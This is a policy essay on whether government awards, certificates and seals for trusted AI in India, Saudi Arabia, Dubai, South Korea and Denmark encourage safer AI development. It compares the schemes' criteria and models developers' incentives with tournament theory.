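# Government awards and seals for trusted AI as an incentive for safer development

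## What a recognition scheme is, and the argument for having one

A recognition scheme is a programme in which a public body names, grades or certifies companies for good conduct, or backs another body that does. Saudi Arabia and Dubai already run such schemes for companies that work with artificial intelligence, and advisers have urged other governments to start their own. People who want safer AI hope that developers will compete for the honour by putting more work into the safety of their systems.

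A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the technical university IIT Madras, drafted the *India AI Governance Guidelines* for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The guidelines, which the government received in November 2025, suggested four incentives to get large numbers of companies to adopt voluntary safeguards. One is "public recognition through certifications, ratings, or endorsement by the government". The other three are access to regulatory sandboxes (controlled trials in which a company can test a product with some legal immunity), technical help such as toolkits, and venture capital for firms that innovate responsibly.

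The committee gives recognition only that one line. It does not specify who would certify or rate, against what standard, or whether a company could lose an endorsement. An annex does mention certification marks as a way to publish audit results, with AI tools in telecom, education, health and law as examples. A passage on small businesses also proposes tax rebates on "certified solutions".

### Why the Indian committee wanted incentives

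The committee had decided against a separate AI law for the time being. It judged that existing statutes on data protection, consumer protection and crime already cover many of the harms AI can do, and it wanted to spare a young industry heavy compliance work. That left voluntary codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification. Companies can adapt these quickly as risks change. They also produce evidence that regulators can use if they later make some of them binding minimum requirements.

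The committee admits that nobody can enforce a voluntary measure in court, and the government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), repeats this. The committee therefore turns to substitutes that "rely on peer pressure, reputational incentives, and institutional oversight". Companies would publish reports on their safety tests, auditors would check their claims, competitors and civil society would report violations, and parliamentary committees would ask questions. Public recognition fits among these substitutes because it gives the state something to offer companies that it has chosen not to compel.

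Much of this reasoning had appeared seven months earlier in Amlan Mohanty's *Making AI Self-Regulation Work* (2025), a paper for IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI. Mohanty, a lawyer who once led public policy for Google in India, later sat on the drafting committee, which cites the paper. The paper argues that self-regulation is unlikely to work without market incentives, which it sorts into financial, regulatory, technical and reputational ones. It describes financial incentives as "arguably the most important", but reputational ones also "play a significant role" because a company can look more trustworthy by publicizing its commitments. The committee adopted the four categories without ranking them.

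The claim about reputation is informed opinion about Indian firms and foreign firms in India. Mohanty interviewed more than a dozen experts, all anonymous, and read the policy literature, but the paper does not measure what any company did in response to recognition. Mohanty also discloses consulting work for organisations that could benefit from the paper's findings. Mohanty expects incentives to become harder to design as the number of target companies grows, and thinks that small and large firms, or domestic and foreign ones, may need different incentives.

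India has since moved some way towards binding rules. In *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, Aryan (2026) reported that officials expected a new government group on AI to push for a single legal framework covering developers of language models and chatbots. In October the telecom regulator proposed requiring operators to report serious AI incidents, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026). The committee had foreseen such a shift, though perhaps not so soon.

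### Five forms, three questions

"Certifications, ratings, or endorsement" covers several different things. An *award* honours the few entrants that judges think are better than the rest. A *certificate* goes to every applicant that meets a fixed standard. A *graded seal* is a certificate with levels, so that buyers can compare the holders. A *public rating* gives a published grade to every firm in a group, including those that did badly and those that never applied. A *pledge* is a company's public promise, which no court can enforce.

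Three questions tell them apart.

| Form | Is the honour scarce? | Does the public learn who did badly? | Does anything material follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | Yes, by design | No | Sometimes a prize; otherwise publicity |
| Certificate | No | No; a firm without one may never have applied | Often, if buyers ask for it |
| Graded seal | Not by rule, though few may reach the top level | Partly; a low level shows, but weak firms can stay out | As for a certificate, and benefits can rise with the level |
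| Public rating | No | Yes | Nothing automatic |
| Pledge | No | No | Usually nothing |

Scarcity makes companies compete. If only one firm can win an award, each has a reason to do slightly more than the others, whereas a firm that has earned a certificate has no reason to go further until the standard rises. A company that expects a poor result will usually not enter, but a public rating names it whether or not it enters. The Indian committee's word "ratings" could mean either a graded seal or a public rating, and the two would put very different pressure on a careless firm.

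The last column distinguishes two kinds of incentive. A *reputational incentive* is a gain or loss to a firm from what others think of it. A *material incentive* is a direct benefit attached to the recognition, such as eligibility for public contracts. A government can add a material incentive to any of the five forms, so the table gives only the usual case.

Pledges differ from other recognition schemes because the company makes its commitments before anyone has judged its conduct. A government can nevertheless make a pledge look much like an endorsement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026,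 *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signers got a seat at the President's table and a good deal of publicity, though nobody had assessed their conduct.

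### Alignment effort and general AI ethics

*Safety practice* means everything a company does about the risks of its systems, including testing, security and incident reporting. *Alignment effort* is one part of it: the staff, money, computing power and time that a developer spends on making its AI systems do what is intended and checking that they do. Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can pick up unwanted behaviours that do not show in ordinary use. Finding them takes researchers and computing time that could have gone into the next product, and sometimes means releasing later than a competitor.

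A company can do well on AI ethics in general and do almost no work on the safety of the underlying model. The Indian committee asks industry to obey the law, adopt voluntary measures on privacy, security, fairness, non-discrimination and transparency, set up a complaints channel, publish reports on the risk of harm, and explore technical tools such as automated bias detection. A firm that sells scheduling software to hospitals, using an AI model rented from another company, could protect patient records, check that the software treats speakers of different languages alike, answer complaints within a week and publish a thorough report. These steps are worthwhile, but the firm did not train the model and may have no means of examining it, so its records would contain almost nothing about how the model would behave in a situation that no one has tried.

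The committee lists loss of control over AI systems among six categories of risk. Its remedies are human approval at critical decision points, automatic circuit breakers where events move too fast for people (it mentions algorithmic trading), monitoring and audit trails. These mostly restrain a system in use and do less about what it learned in training. The committee also says in general terms that India will govern applications of AI and leave the underlying technology unregulated. Mohanty goes further and suggests that the risk of "superintelligence" may need no regulatory intervention yet, because there is no tangible evidence of harm, while chemical, biological and nuclear threats will probably need binding rules. Using recognition to encourage more alignment work therefore extends the Indian proposal, and neither the committee nor Mohanty argues for it.

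The extension matters most for *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a company may publish a *safety framework*, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework might say, for instance, that if tests show a model can seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company will hold it back until stronger safeguards are ready. Far more companies build on frontier developers' models than develop such models themselves. A scheme open to every AI company will therefore mostly assess firms like the hospital supplier, and a standard that suits those firms may require very little of a frontier developer beyond what it already does.

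### Two hard cases

Suppose a ministry keeps a list of approved AI suppliers and admits only certified firms. Mohanty proposes something close to this, with voluntary frameworks as a precondition for public contracts and for money from the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. The certificate is still recognition, because somebody has judged the firm's conduct against a standard, and the list is a material incentive attached to it. A firm can decline the certificate and sell to private customers, so the arrangement meets Mohanty's conditions for self-regulation, which are that companies opt in and face no legal penalty for staying out. If the law barred uncertified firms from selling to anyone, the certificate would be a licence and would fall outside the definition. When firms on such a list improve, the contracts, rather than the honour, may explain all of the improvement.

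The other case dates from the day of the Indian launch, when the Press Information Bureau (2025) press release on the guidelines also announced the winners of a government hackathon. Teams had used AI to locate mineral deposits from geological and remote-sensing data, and first prize was ₹10 lakh (one million rupees). The hackathon was not a recognition scheme, although it had few winners, public praise and state backing, as an award does. The government was paying for a result, so the judges had no need to ask how the winners treat personal data or test their other systems, and winning is not evidence about either. A prize for solving a set problem in alignment research would not be a recognition scheme either. It might be an excellent use of public money, but it would pay for a piece of research from whoever produced it, quite possibly a student with no company.

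### The argument in five premises

The case for recognition as a spur to safer AI needs all of the following to be true.

1. The honour is worth more to a developer than the effort and delay it costs.
2. Judges can recognise real safety work.
3. Customers, staff, investors or the state reward recognised firms.
4. Firms respond by changing their practice.
5. The gains exceed the harm done by misplaced trust, favouritism or delayed law.

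A little algebra shows how the first three hang together. Let V be the value of the honour to a developer and C the cost of some extra safety work, including sales lost to a later release. Let q be the developer's chance of recognition without the work and p its chance with it. The work pays for itself only if

(p − q) × V > C.

Say the honour is worth $10 million and the work would raise the chance of getting it from 40% to 60%. The developer should then spend up to $2 million, a fifth of what the honour is worth. (The figures are invented.)

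The difference between p and q depends on the judges' skill. If they cannot tell months of testing from a well-written policy document, the two chances are nearly equal and even a very valuable honour will not lead to extra work. It may instead encourage *ethics washing*, the use of an ethical appearance to gain trust or avoid rules without any change in practice. Some managers may want the honour for its own sake, but most of its value, V, has to come from people who buy, invest, take jobs or award contracts differently because of it. Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, ties both the judging and the honour's value to conditions outside the company, arguing that voluntary commitments need independent audits with clear rules and a competitive market in which customers can go elsewhere.

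Even if the benefits of seeking recognition outweigh the costs for a firm, the argument needs a separate premise that the firm will change its practice, because a scheme can look successful without changing anything. Companies that were already careful are the most likely to apply and to win, so recognised firms may well be safer than others even if the scheme had no effect. This is a *selection effect*, a difference that existed before the recognition. Accounting for it requires knowing what the same firms did beforehand, or what similar firms did without the chance of recognition. A firm that does respond may simply move staff from safety work that the judges don't look at to work that they do.

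The final premise is about the scheme's effects on everyone other than developers. A scheme could get developers to make a real effort and still do harm on balance, if the public trusts a recognised system more than it deserves, if officials favour national champions, or if legislators decide that the seal has made a law unnecessary. The Indian committee answers the last worry by saying that voluntary measures come first and supply the evidence for binding ones. Malhotra credits the committee with leaving room for binding duties, but doubts that they will come soon enough or be strong enough. Malhotra also fears that, in the meantime, conscientious companies will carry the burden of compliance while bad ones escape it and dominant firms bend the standards to suit themselves.

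## What existing government schemes for trusted AI reward

A developer that wants an honour will work on whatever the judges assess, so a scheme's criteria matter more than its name. Saudi Arabia and Dubai certify AI companies directly. In South Korea, a telecoms standards association certifies AI models and the organisations that use AI, while ministers allow a newspaper to use their titles for its annual awards. Danish business groups back a seal for digital responsibility with their government's support. The same five questions apply to each scheme: who judges, on what evidence, against what criteria, what a company receives, and how many have joined. The official announcements describe the ceremonies in detail but include little about the evidence.

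### Saudi Arabia's incentive tags

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) regulates AI in the kingdom and is also responsible for developing the industry. The idea of badges goes back at least to September 2023, when SDAIA published the second version of its AI ethics principles after a public consultation. The principles cover any public, private or non-profit body that designs, deploys or uses AI in the country. According to DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia*, SDAIA may give "motivational badges" to bodies that put them into practice. Al Eqtisadiah's *منتدى أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي يبحث حوكمة القطاع من الرياض* (2026) lists seven principles: integrity and fairness, security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, and accountability and responsibility.

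Companies mostly check themselves. According to Legal Community MENA's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles 2.0*, a body that adopts the principles appoints a Responsible AI Officer and an AI System Assessor, assesses its own compliance, and can choose to register with SDAIA. The badge is meant to motivate the bodies that register, and probably also to influence which AI tools the public trusts. By the end of 2024 SDAIA had put a self-assessment tool on its National Data Governance Platform, a website for government agencies, private companies and independent developers. El Independiente's *Saudi Arabia shows leadership in AI ethics with online self-assessment tool* (2024), which reads like promotional copy, says the tool will raise "AI maturity" and encourage investment.

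In January 2025 SDAIA turned this into a formal accreditation for AI service providers. Applicants go through an assessment on the same platform, and the most dedicated earn one of five "incentive tags": conscious, adoptive, committed, reliable or pioneer. They may also receive an accreditation certificate, which lasts a year, according to Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site. The time limit is a good design in principle, because it stops companies from relying indefinitely on one good year.

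What the five levels measure is less clear. Zawya reports both that the tags reflect maturity and that SDAIA sorts them by level of risk. In management jargon, maturity is how well established an organisation's procedures are, including whether it has written rules, someone responsible for them, and regular checks. Risk is how much harm the product could do. A firm with mature procedures can still make a high-risk product, such as diagnostic software. The names of the levels fit maturity better, and Middle East AI News' *SDAIA certifies 40 AI Service Providers in Saudi Arabia* describes them that way. Neither account explains what a firm has to do to move from "committed" to "reliable".

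It is also unclear how much SDAIA verifies. If the tag rests mainly on the answers a company enters into the platform, a careless company whose Responsible AI Officer answers confidently could do well. SDAIA may send staff to inspect systems and records, but the published accounts mention only the platform's assessment tools.

Less than a week after announcing the accreditation, SDAIA gave the first certificates to 40 entities at the end of a two-day meeting in Riyadh attended by more than 700 officials from government and business. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA's National Data Management Office Director Awards AI Service Provider Accreditation Certificates* reports that all 40, including the local technology companies Elm, Lucidya, Mozn, Quant and SCAI, had met the requirements for ethical maturity in their products and services.

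A company can't overhaul its testing in six days. Some of the 40 companies had probably started earlier, since "early adopters" of the badges spoke at the same meeting and the prospect of a badge had been public for more than a year. Even so, the first certificates probably went to firms largely for what they already did or had on paper, which is very close to a pure selection effect.

In September 2026, SDAIA gave out another round of AI ethics badges, to more than 20 companies, at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh, according to Arab News' *Companies, tech specialists, and global hackathon winners at Riyadh UNESCO forum* (2026). The badges recognised the companies' "efforts" to apply ethical and regulatory principles, which is a modest claim. SDAIA organised the forum with UNESCO, so the badges SDAIA awarded carried some of the prestige of a United Nations body.

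The two batches should not be added together, because the January 2025 certificates ran for one year and have lapsed unless the holders renewed them, and some companies may be in both groups. The scheme's start date is also uncertain. Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026) reports that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, told the forum that the kingdom had launched the badges in 2026, along with a national framework for managing AI risks. He may have meant a revised version. Neither news report gives the number of current holders at each of the five levels, which would show whether the scheme is growing and whether companies move up.

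Holders receive a certificate, a tag and a ceremony attended by officials. SDAIA's announcement mentions incentives in general terms but not public contracts, tax relief or lighter supervision, so the reward is mostly reputational. Middle East AI News nevertheless interpreted the speed of the first awards as a signal that Saudi companies should get a certificate.

### Dubai's AI Seal

Dubai's scheme is easier to judge because its operator has published what the grades mean. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, part of the Dubai Future Foundation, launched the AI Seal in January 2025. According to the launch announcement, carried in Entrepreneur Middle East as *Dubai Introduces AI Seal to Certify Trusted AI Companies*, the seal would create a network of trusted companies that government and business could rely on for "secure and responsible AI solutions". Any Dubai-licensed company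 that sells AI or builds it into its products can apply for free, and the centre's staff assess the application. A successful company gets a serial number that customers can look up and a place in one of six tiers: E, D, C, B, A and, at the top, S.

On the scheme's web page, *Dubai AI Seal* (2025), the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence explains that the seal's tiers "reflect the level of economic contribution the recipient has", with S standing for the highest impact on Dubai's AI economy. The seal's stated objective is to speed up the growth of the city's AI industry. The page discusses trust but does not connect a higher tier with safer products.

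The more detailed criteria also concern the kind of business the applicant runs. Middle East AI News' *325 companies apply for Dubai AI Seal* (2025) lists the company's AI workforce, product maturity, research and development in the United Arab Emirates, and industry partnerships. Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* gives examples from the application form, on which applicants state whether they write machine-learning libraries for other developers, sell software with AI in it, or use AI in a product that they do not market as AI. Because these are only examples, the form may also cover testing or security, but the centre does not mention either in its explanation of the tiers.

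Suppose two hypothetical companies apply. The first employs six people in Dubai, sells a tool that summarises medical notes, and spends a third of its payroll on checking the summaries for errors. The second has a 200-person AI laboratory in the city, partnerships with several banks, and a chatbot that nobody has properly tested in Arabic. Under the published criteria, the second company should get the higher tier.

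A hospital manager who saw the two seals side by side would probably conclude the opposite about which supplier to trust with patients' records, because letter grades usually rank quality and the government's own headline for the scheme is about "trusted AI". The manager could find the real meaning on the centre's website, but would first have to suspect that the letters don't have their usual meaning.

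Several recipients described the seal as if it graded ethics. IBM and e&, the Emirati telecoms group, were among the first companies in Tier S. In Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*, IBM's regional manager, Shukri Eid, said the recognition underscored the company's commitment to AI that is "secure, transparent, and aligned with ethical principles". Dena Almansoori, who heads AI and data at e&, said it validated "the rigorous AI standards we uphold". Bahman Kazemian, chief executive of a smaller holder, InnovaSense, called it "the gold standard for ethical and human-centric AI". These companies may well be careful, but a grade for economic contribution is not evidence of that. The government shares responsibility for the confusion because one of its offices published the statements.

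The seal does give buyers useful information before they sign a contract. Officials have counted more than 800 specialist AI firms in Dubai, and some customers struggle to tell them apart. The centre promises to admit only businesses that actually provide AI technology, and Fintech News describes the benefit to buyers as protection against misleading claims. "Trusted" here means roughly that the supplier exists, has a licence and can do the kind of work it advertises, but the label has little to do with how the supplier's models behave.

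The seal gives companies little incentive to make their AI safer. A Tier B company that wants to reach Tier A can improve its chances by hiring more AI staff in Dubai or moving some research there. Months of extra testing would cost it money and delay its products without doing much for its grade. Better judges or a more valuable seal would not change this, because the problem is the criteria.

Suppliers already need the seal to take part in government-led AI projects, and Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers* reports that the emirate's finance department has urged public bodies to give AI contracts only to suppliers that hold it. Baker McKenzie was unsure whether the other emirates or the federal government would recognise the seal.

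By April 2025, 325 companies had applied. Middle East AI News first reported that all of them had received the seal, then corrected the story. The applicants equal about 40% of the roughly 800 specialist firms, but companies that only use AI in their products can also apply, so the share of eligible companies that applied is smaller. The Dubai Media Office names nine recipients but gives no total for awards or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seal is hard to get.

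Dubai also has a scheme that seems to come closer to rewarding conduct than the AI Seal, which starts from what a company brings to the city. In 2024, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law, published a certification framework for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. The framework is concerned first with what a system does with that data. Baker McKenzie describes it as a separate accreditation that helps firms comply with the centre's law.

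### South Korea's certificate and its ministers' awards

South Korea has both a certificate and an award. The certificate is the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT), granted by the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA). *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’* (Yun, 2026) describes it as private and self-regulatory, so it is only marginally a government scheme. The government of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, applied for certification itself and in May 2026 became the first holder in CAT's category for AI governance.

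TTA judged the province against ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI. It looked at decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance, and risk management, according to DigitalToday, a Korean technology site. Gyeonggi has set up a chain of responsibility with the governor at the top. A committee deliberates and advises, an AI bureau manages the overall system, and each office uses AI in its own work. This means someone has to answer for an automated decision if a resident complains about it. However, TTA reviewed the province's procedures and not the models it uses.

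Two months later TTA certified a language model, Mideum K 2.5 Pro, which the telecoms company KT had developed itself. The model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and KT designed it for business automation, customer service and companies' internal work. An earlier model in the series had also passed, and KT announced that no other Korean series had passed twice in a row. This is the only honour described here that clearly went to a model the applicant had built. It therefore comes closest to rewarding alignment effort, because KT, unlike Gyeonggi, could change how the model learned to behave.

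How close it comes depends on what TTA tested, which Yun's article, which follows KT's announcement, does not describe. The article instead reports benchmark results. The model outscored similar-sized ones from Alibaba and Naver on a general index of ability, and completed about 87% of tasks in a test of whether a model can operate real systems. The second result mainly measures ability, though the article takes it as proof of accuracy and stability. A buyer cannot tell from a completion rate alone whether a model gave up on the remaining 13% of tasks or made harmful mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong customer's order.

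Park Jae-hyung, who heads a research institute at KT, expects competition among AI models in industry to shift towards reliability. This is close to the hope behind recognition schemes in general, but Park made the forecast on the day KT announced its own certificate. If it becomes normal to require a new certificate for each model, TTA would at least have regular chances to look again. Neither DigitalToday nor Yun reports how many CAT certificates TTA has granted.

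The award is a more conventional contest. The Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, held its third Asia AI Awards in Seoul in December 2025. Five experts from universities, industry and research institutes judged companies on statements of achievement that the companies had submitted (The Asia Business Daily, *Spotlight on AI Companies with Technological Excellence*, 2025). The criteria included technological capability, innovation, ethics, social contribution and data security. Companies have an incentive to fill such statements with their successes and are unlikely to mention tests they skipped.

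The state's contribution was to let the awards be given in ministers' names. SK Telecom and the software company Hancom each received one in the name of the Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Science and ICT. The newspaper credits SK Telecom with popularising AI through its everyday assistant, A.Dot, and with raising productivity through a related work tool. Hancom won praise for "AI data sovereignty", built on the large volume of documents that public institutions hold. A third company, Intellivix, received an award in the name of the Minister of SMEs and Startups for a monitoring system that uses generative AI. None of these reasons concerns preventing an AI system from doing harm.

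Sky Worldwide, one of ten winners, received the prize for ethics for leading the ethical use of AI while helping various industries adopt it. The newspaper does not name a minister in connection with that prize.

When an award has several criteria, a company can make up for poor ethics with good technology, which weakens the award as an incentive for safety. The newspaper's report gives no weights, but suppose the judges weighted the five criteria equally. A company with full marks on four criteria and zero on ethics would score 80% and beat a company that scored 75% on everything. Judges can prevent this by requiring a minimum score for ethics, but the newspaper mentions no such rule.

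### Denmark's D-seal

The Danish scheme is older, and AI is only part of it. The D-seal, which its backers announced in 2019 and launched in 2021, covers IT security and responsible use of data in a single label. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists its backers as the Danish Industry Foundation, two large business federations, an association of small firms and the Danish Consumer Council. The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supports the scheme, but the D-seal organisation is private and independent. The Consumer Council gives consumers a representative among the backers, whereas the accounts of the Saudi and Dubai schemes mention none.

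Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that an advisory board of more than 20 specialists set eight domains for the Danish list of criteria, including IT security, privacy, AI and data ethics. The number of criteria a company has to meet depends on its size, its business model, its use of data and IT, and its impact on people. A small shop with an online order form therefore has fewer to meet than a company whose software helps decide who gets a loan. The list is meant for ordinary companies that hold other people's data, but a government could use the same approach to write a much longer one for frontier developers.

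The seal goes to the company, not to any product, so it doesn't show that a particular AI system has been tested. Companies can use the self-evaluation tool for free but pay an annual fee to display the seal, so those that keep it have to decide each year that it is worth the money. The security company Dubex was seeking the seal at the launch. Its technology chief, Jacob Herbst, expected the seal to strengthen the firm's position abroad because European and American customers were increasingly interested in privacy, but no customer had yet responded to it.

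More than 50 companies were going through certification when the scheme opened five years ago, but Information Age and the OECD do not report how many finished. The latest dated item in the OECD's entry is a March 2023 case about UNIwise, which supplies an online examination platform to European institutions. The launch figure may therefore not match current membership, and the scheme may have changed since then.

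### What no scheme measures

| Scheme | Who judges | Evidence | Criteria | What a company receives | Reported uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi accreditation and tags | SDAIA, the state's AI authority | Assessment on a government platform; outside checks unclear | Seven ethics principles, with five levels of maturity | Certificate and tag for one year; ceremony | 40 entities in January 2025; more than 20 in September 2026 |
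| Dubai AI Seal | Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence | Online application | Genuine AI business; tier set by economic contribution | Seal, tier and serial number; access to government AI projects | 325 applicants by April 2025; number of awards not reported |
| Korean CAT certificate | TTA, a standards association | TTA's own review | ISO/IEC 38507 for governance; tests for models not reported | Certificate and mark | Gyeonggi and KT in 2026; total not reported |
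| Asia AI Awards, South Korea | Five experts, for a newspaper | Companies' own statements | Technology, innovation, ethics, social contribution, data security | A prize, in some cases in a minister's name | Ten winners in 2025 |
| Danish D-seal | An independent private organisation | Self-evaluation, then certification | Eight domains; more criteria for some companies than others | Right to display the seal, for an annual fee | More than 50 in certification at the 2021 launch |

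None of the five schemes lists alignment effort among its published criteria, and a developer that did no alignment work could meet Dubai's criteria in full. Under the Saudi principle of reliability and safety, a demanding assessor could ask how a developer looks for unwanted behaviour that a model picked up in training. TTA may have looked for such behaviour in KT's model. But the organisers do not report asking any applicant how many people or how much computing power it devotes to this work, or whether it has ever delayed a release because of what it found.

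This is understandable, since Dubai wanted a larger AI industry and easier purchasing, and the Danish groups wanted customers to trust how firms handle data. Most of the named holders sell AI for a particular trade, such as health or property, or run a telephone network. They would often have little to say if an examiner asked about alignment research, and that would not always be their fault.

No frontier developer appears among the named holders. IBM is the most famous of them. KT and SK Telecom have their own language models, but KT compared its model with others of about 30 billion parameters, not with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. One of those three developers could be among Dubai's 325 applicants, most of which the Dubai Media Office does not name. If so, a top grade would mainly reflect how much business the developer does in Dubai.

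It is still unclear whether the schemes have changed what any company does. The organisers count applications, certificates and winners. They do not, in any of the announcements described above, compare a holder's safety practice before and after it received the award or seal, or compare holders with similar firms that did not take part. Recipients' warm statements do not show that the schemes changed anything, because a company that changed nothing would be just as pleased with its seal.

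Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Saudi certificates expire after a year, so SDAIA could publish how many returning companies moved up or down a level, and inspect a random sample to check whether those moves reflected real changes. TTA has now examined two generations of KT's models and could publish the results side by side. Buyers could then see whether the second model was safer than the first, although a difference would not prove that the certificate caused it.

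## How an award changes what competing developers choose to do

There is no before-and-after evidence from the existing schemes, so the first premise, that developers value the honour more than the effort and delay needed to earn it, rests mostly on theory. Economists have long studied how contests affect employees, and since at least 2013 researchers have modelled races between AI developers. Nearly all of this work is deduction from assumptions about idealised contestants. The players in the one experiment described below were individuals, not companies.

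### An award for the safer of two developers

Suppose two AI developers compete for a government award that is worth $40 million to the winner in extra sales, easier hiring and so on. Each chooses an amount of safety effort, e, which it counts in points. A point might be one more round of testing. Effort costs e² million dollars, so the first point costs $1 million and the fifth costs $9 million, because a sensible developer does the cheap checks first. The award goes to the higher score, and scores include some luck:

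chance of winning = 0.5 + 0.1 × (own effort − rival's effort),

kept between 0 and 1. (All the figures are invented.)

One more point of effort adds 10 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning $40 million, which is worth $4 million whatever the rival does. At effort e, extra effort costs 2e million dollars per point. A developer gains by adding effort until this cost reaches $4 million, so 2e = 4 and e = 2. Each developer therefore spends $4 million on safety work, but its chance of winning is still 50% because its rival does the same.

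This is a simple case of a general model by Lazear and Rosen. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981) offers an explanation of why a company's president may earn three times as much as a vice-president of similar skill: the president's salary is a prize that makes everyone below work harder. In the model, contestants add effort until its marginal cost equals the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes, multiplied by the rate at which extra effort raises the chance of winning (0.1 here). The prizes affect effort only through this gap. If the ministry also gave the loser a commendation worth $20 million, the gap would halve and each developer would do one point of work instead of two.

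Safety work also delays release. Suppose each point of effort costs a further $3 million in lost sales. The marginal cost is then 2e + 3, and setting it equal to 4 gives e = 0.5. If delay costs $4 million a point, effort falls to zero, even though both developers still want the award. With these judges, an award has to be worth more than ten times the cost of delay per point to produce any safety work, so a developer that loses $100 million per point would do none for an award worth less than $1 billion.

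An award motivates neither developer when one is far ahead, even if delay costs less. Suppose delay again costs $3 million a point, and one developer starts 8 points ahead because of good work in earlier years. The other would need 4 points of effort to have even a 10% chance of winning. That effort would cost $28 million for a chance worth $4 million, so that developer gives up. The leader is then certain to win without doing anything, so it stops too.

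Lazear and Rosen propose a handicap when contestants' abilities are known but unequal. In the example, a 4-point handicap leaves the trailing developer with a 10% chance of winning, and both developers go back to half a point of effort. An award for the most improved developer would work similarly, but it might go to the less safe of the two, and the public would have to understand that. Separate categories for large and small developers are another option, but they need entry rules. In Lazear and Rosen's model, weak contestants don't choose the weaker league on their own, because the stronger one offers better prizes.

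### A certificate worth the same amount

If a certificate worth $40 million to every developer that reaches a fixed bar replaces the award, and delay still costs $3 million per point, both developers will meet a bar of 4 points. Each spends $16 million on effort and loses $12 million to delay, for a net gain of $12 million. A bar of 6 would cost each developer $54 million, so neither would try to reach it. Developers break even at a bar of 5, which costs exactly $40 million.

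| Arrangement | Effort by each | Cost to each | Expected net gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award, no delay cost | 2 | $4m | $16m |
| Award, delay $3m a point | 0.5 | $1.75m | $18.25m |
| Award, delay $4m a point | 0 | $0 | $20m |
| Award, delay $3m, 8-point head start | 0 | $0 | $40m for the leader, nothing for the laggard |
| Certificate at 4 points, delay $3m | 4 | $28m | $12m |
| Certificate at 6 points, delay $3m | 0 | $0 | $0 |

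When developers are evenly matched, they profit most from an award if it leads them to do no extra safety work. Industry enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence that an award makes development safer.

The comparison is a little unfair to the award, because two certificates are together worth $80 million to the developers while the award is worth $40 million, and a certificate that everybody holds may be worth less to each holder. Suppose it is worth only $20 million to each developer when both have it. Both would still meet a bar at 3 points, because doing so would cost each $18 million, and meeting it takes six times the effort the award produces.

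Most of the certificate's advantage comes from the example's assumption that the certifier measures effort perfectly, while luck affects the award. If luck affected certification in the same way, so that each point of effort added 10 percentage points to the chance of passing, a developer would again gain $4 million per point and again stop at 0.5 points. Lazear and Rosen make the general point that trying to beat a fixed standard can give a worker the same incentive as trying to beat a rival. A certificate whose examiners cannot reliably distinguish 4 points of work from 2 would do no better than an award.

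Ranking developers has advantages over setting a fixed bar. It may be easier to tell which of two developers is more careful than to say how careful either is, and Lazear and Rosen think contests suit this situation. Errors that affect every developer equally also leave the ranking unchanged. If the safety tests turn out to be far too easy, all the scores rise together, whereas every developer would pass a fixed bar. A ministry that sets a bar also has to know roughly what the work costs. In the example, a bar at 4 gets four points of effort from each developer and a bar at 6 gets none, and officials could easily misjudge the bar by that much when the technology changes every few months.

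### Levels and grades

A single bar also suits only one kind of developer. Suppose that effort and delay cost the second developer twice as much as the first. Meeting a bar at 4 points would cost it $56 million, so it doesn't try for the award and makes no safety effort. A graded seal could add a lower level at 2 points, which would cost the second developer $20 million and the first $10 million. If the lower level is worth $21 million, the second developer takes it and the first stays at the top, for a total of six points of effort. If the lower level is worth $25 million, the first developer also chooses it, because it gains $15 million there and only $12 million at the top. Total effort then falls back to four points because the developer that was best at safety has halved its effort. A lower level must therefore be worth enough to attract weaker firms, but not so much that stronger firms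 prefer it to the top level.

An award scheme may motivate developers better with broad grades than with exact scores. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, found that grades such as A, B and C often have this advantage for students who care mainly about their rank in class. With exact marks, a strong student who makes little effort and scores 85 still ranks above a weak one who scores 70. If everything below 90 is a B, the two rank equally, so the strong student has a reason to work harder. Similarly, a fixed top grade at 12 points could motivate the leader with the 8-point head start to improve, since four more points cost $28 million and the grade is worth $40 million. The best scheme in *Grading exams* also gives fewer A's than there are top-quality students, and fixed grade boundaries work better than grading on a curve as long as the students' scores are independent of one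 another.

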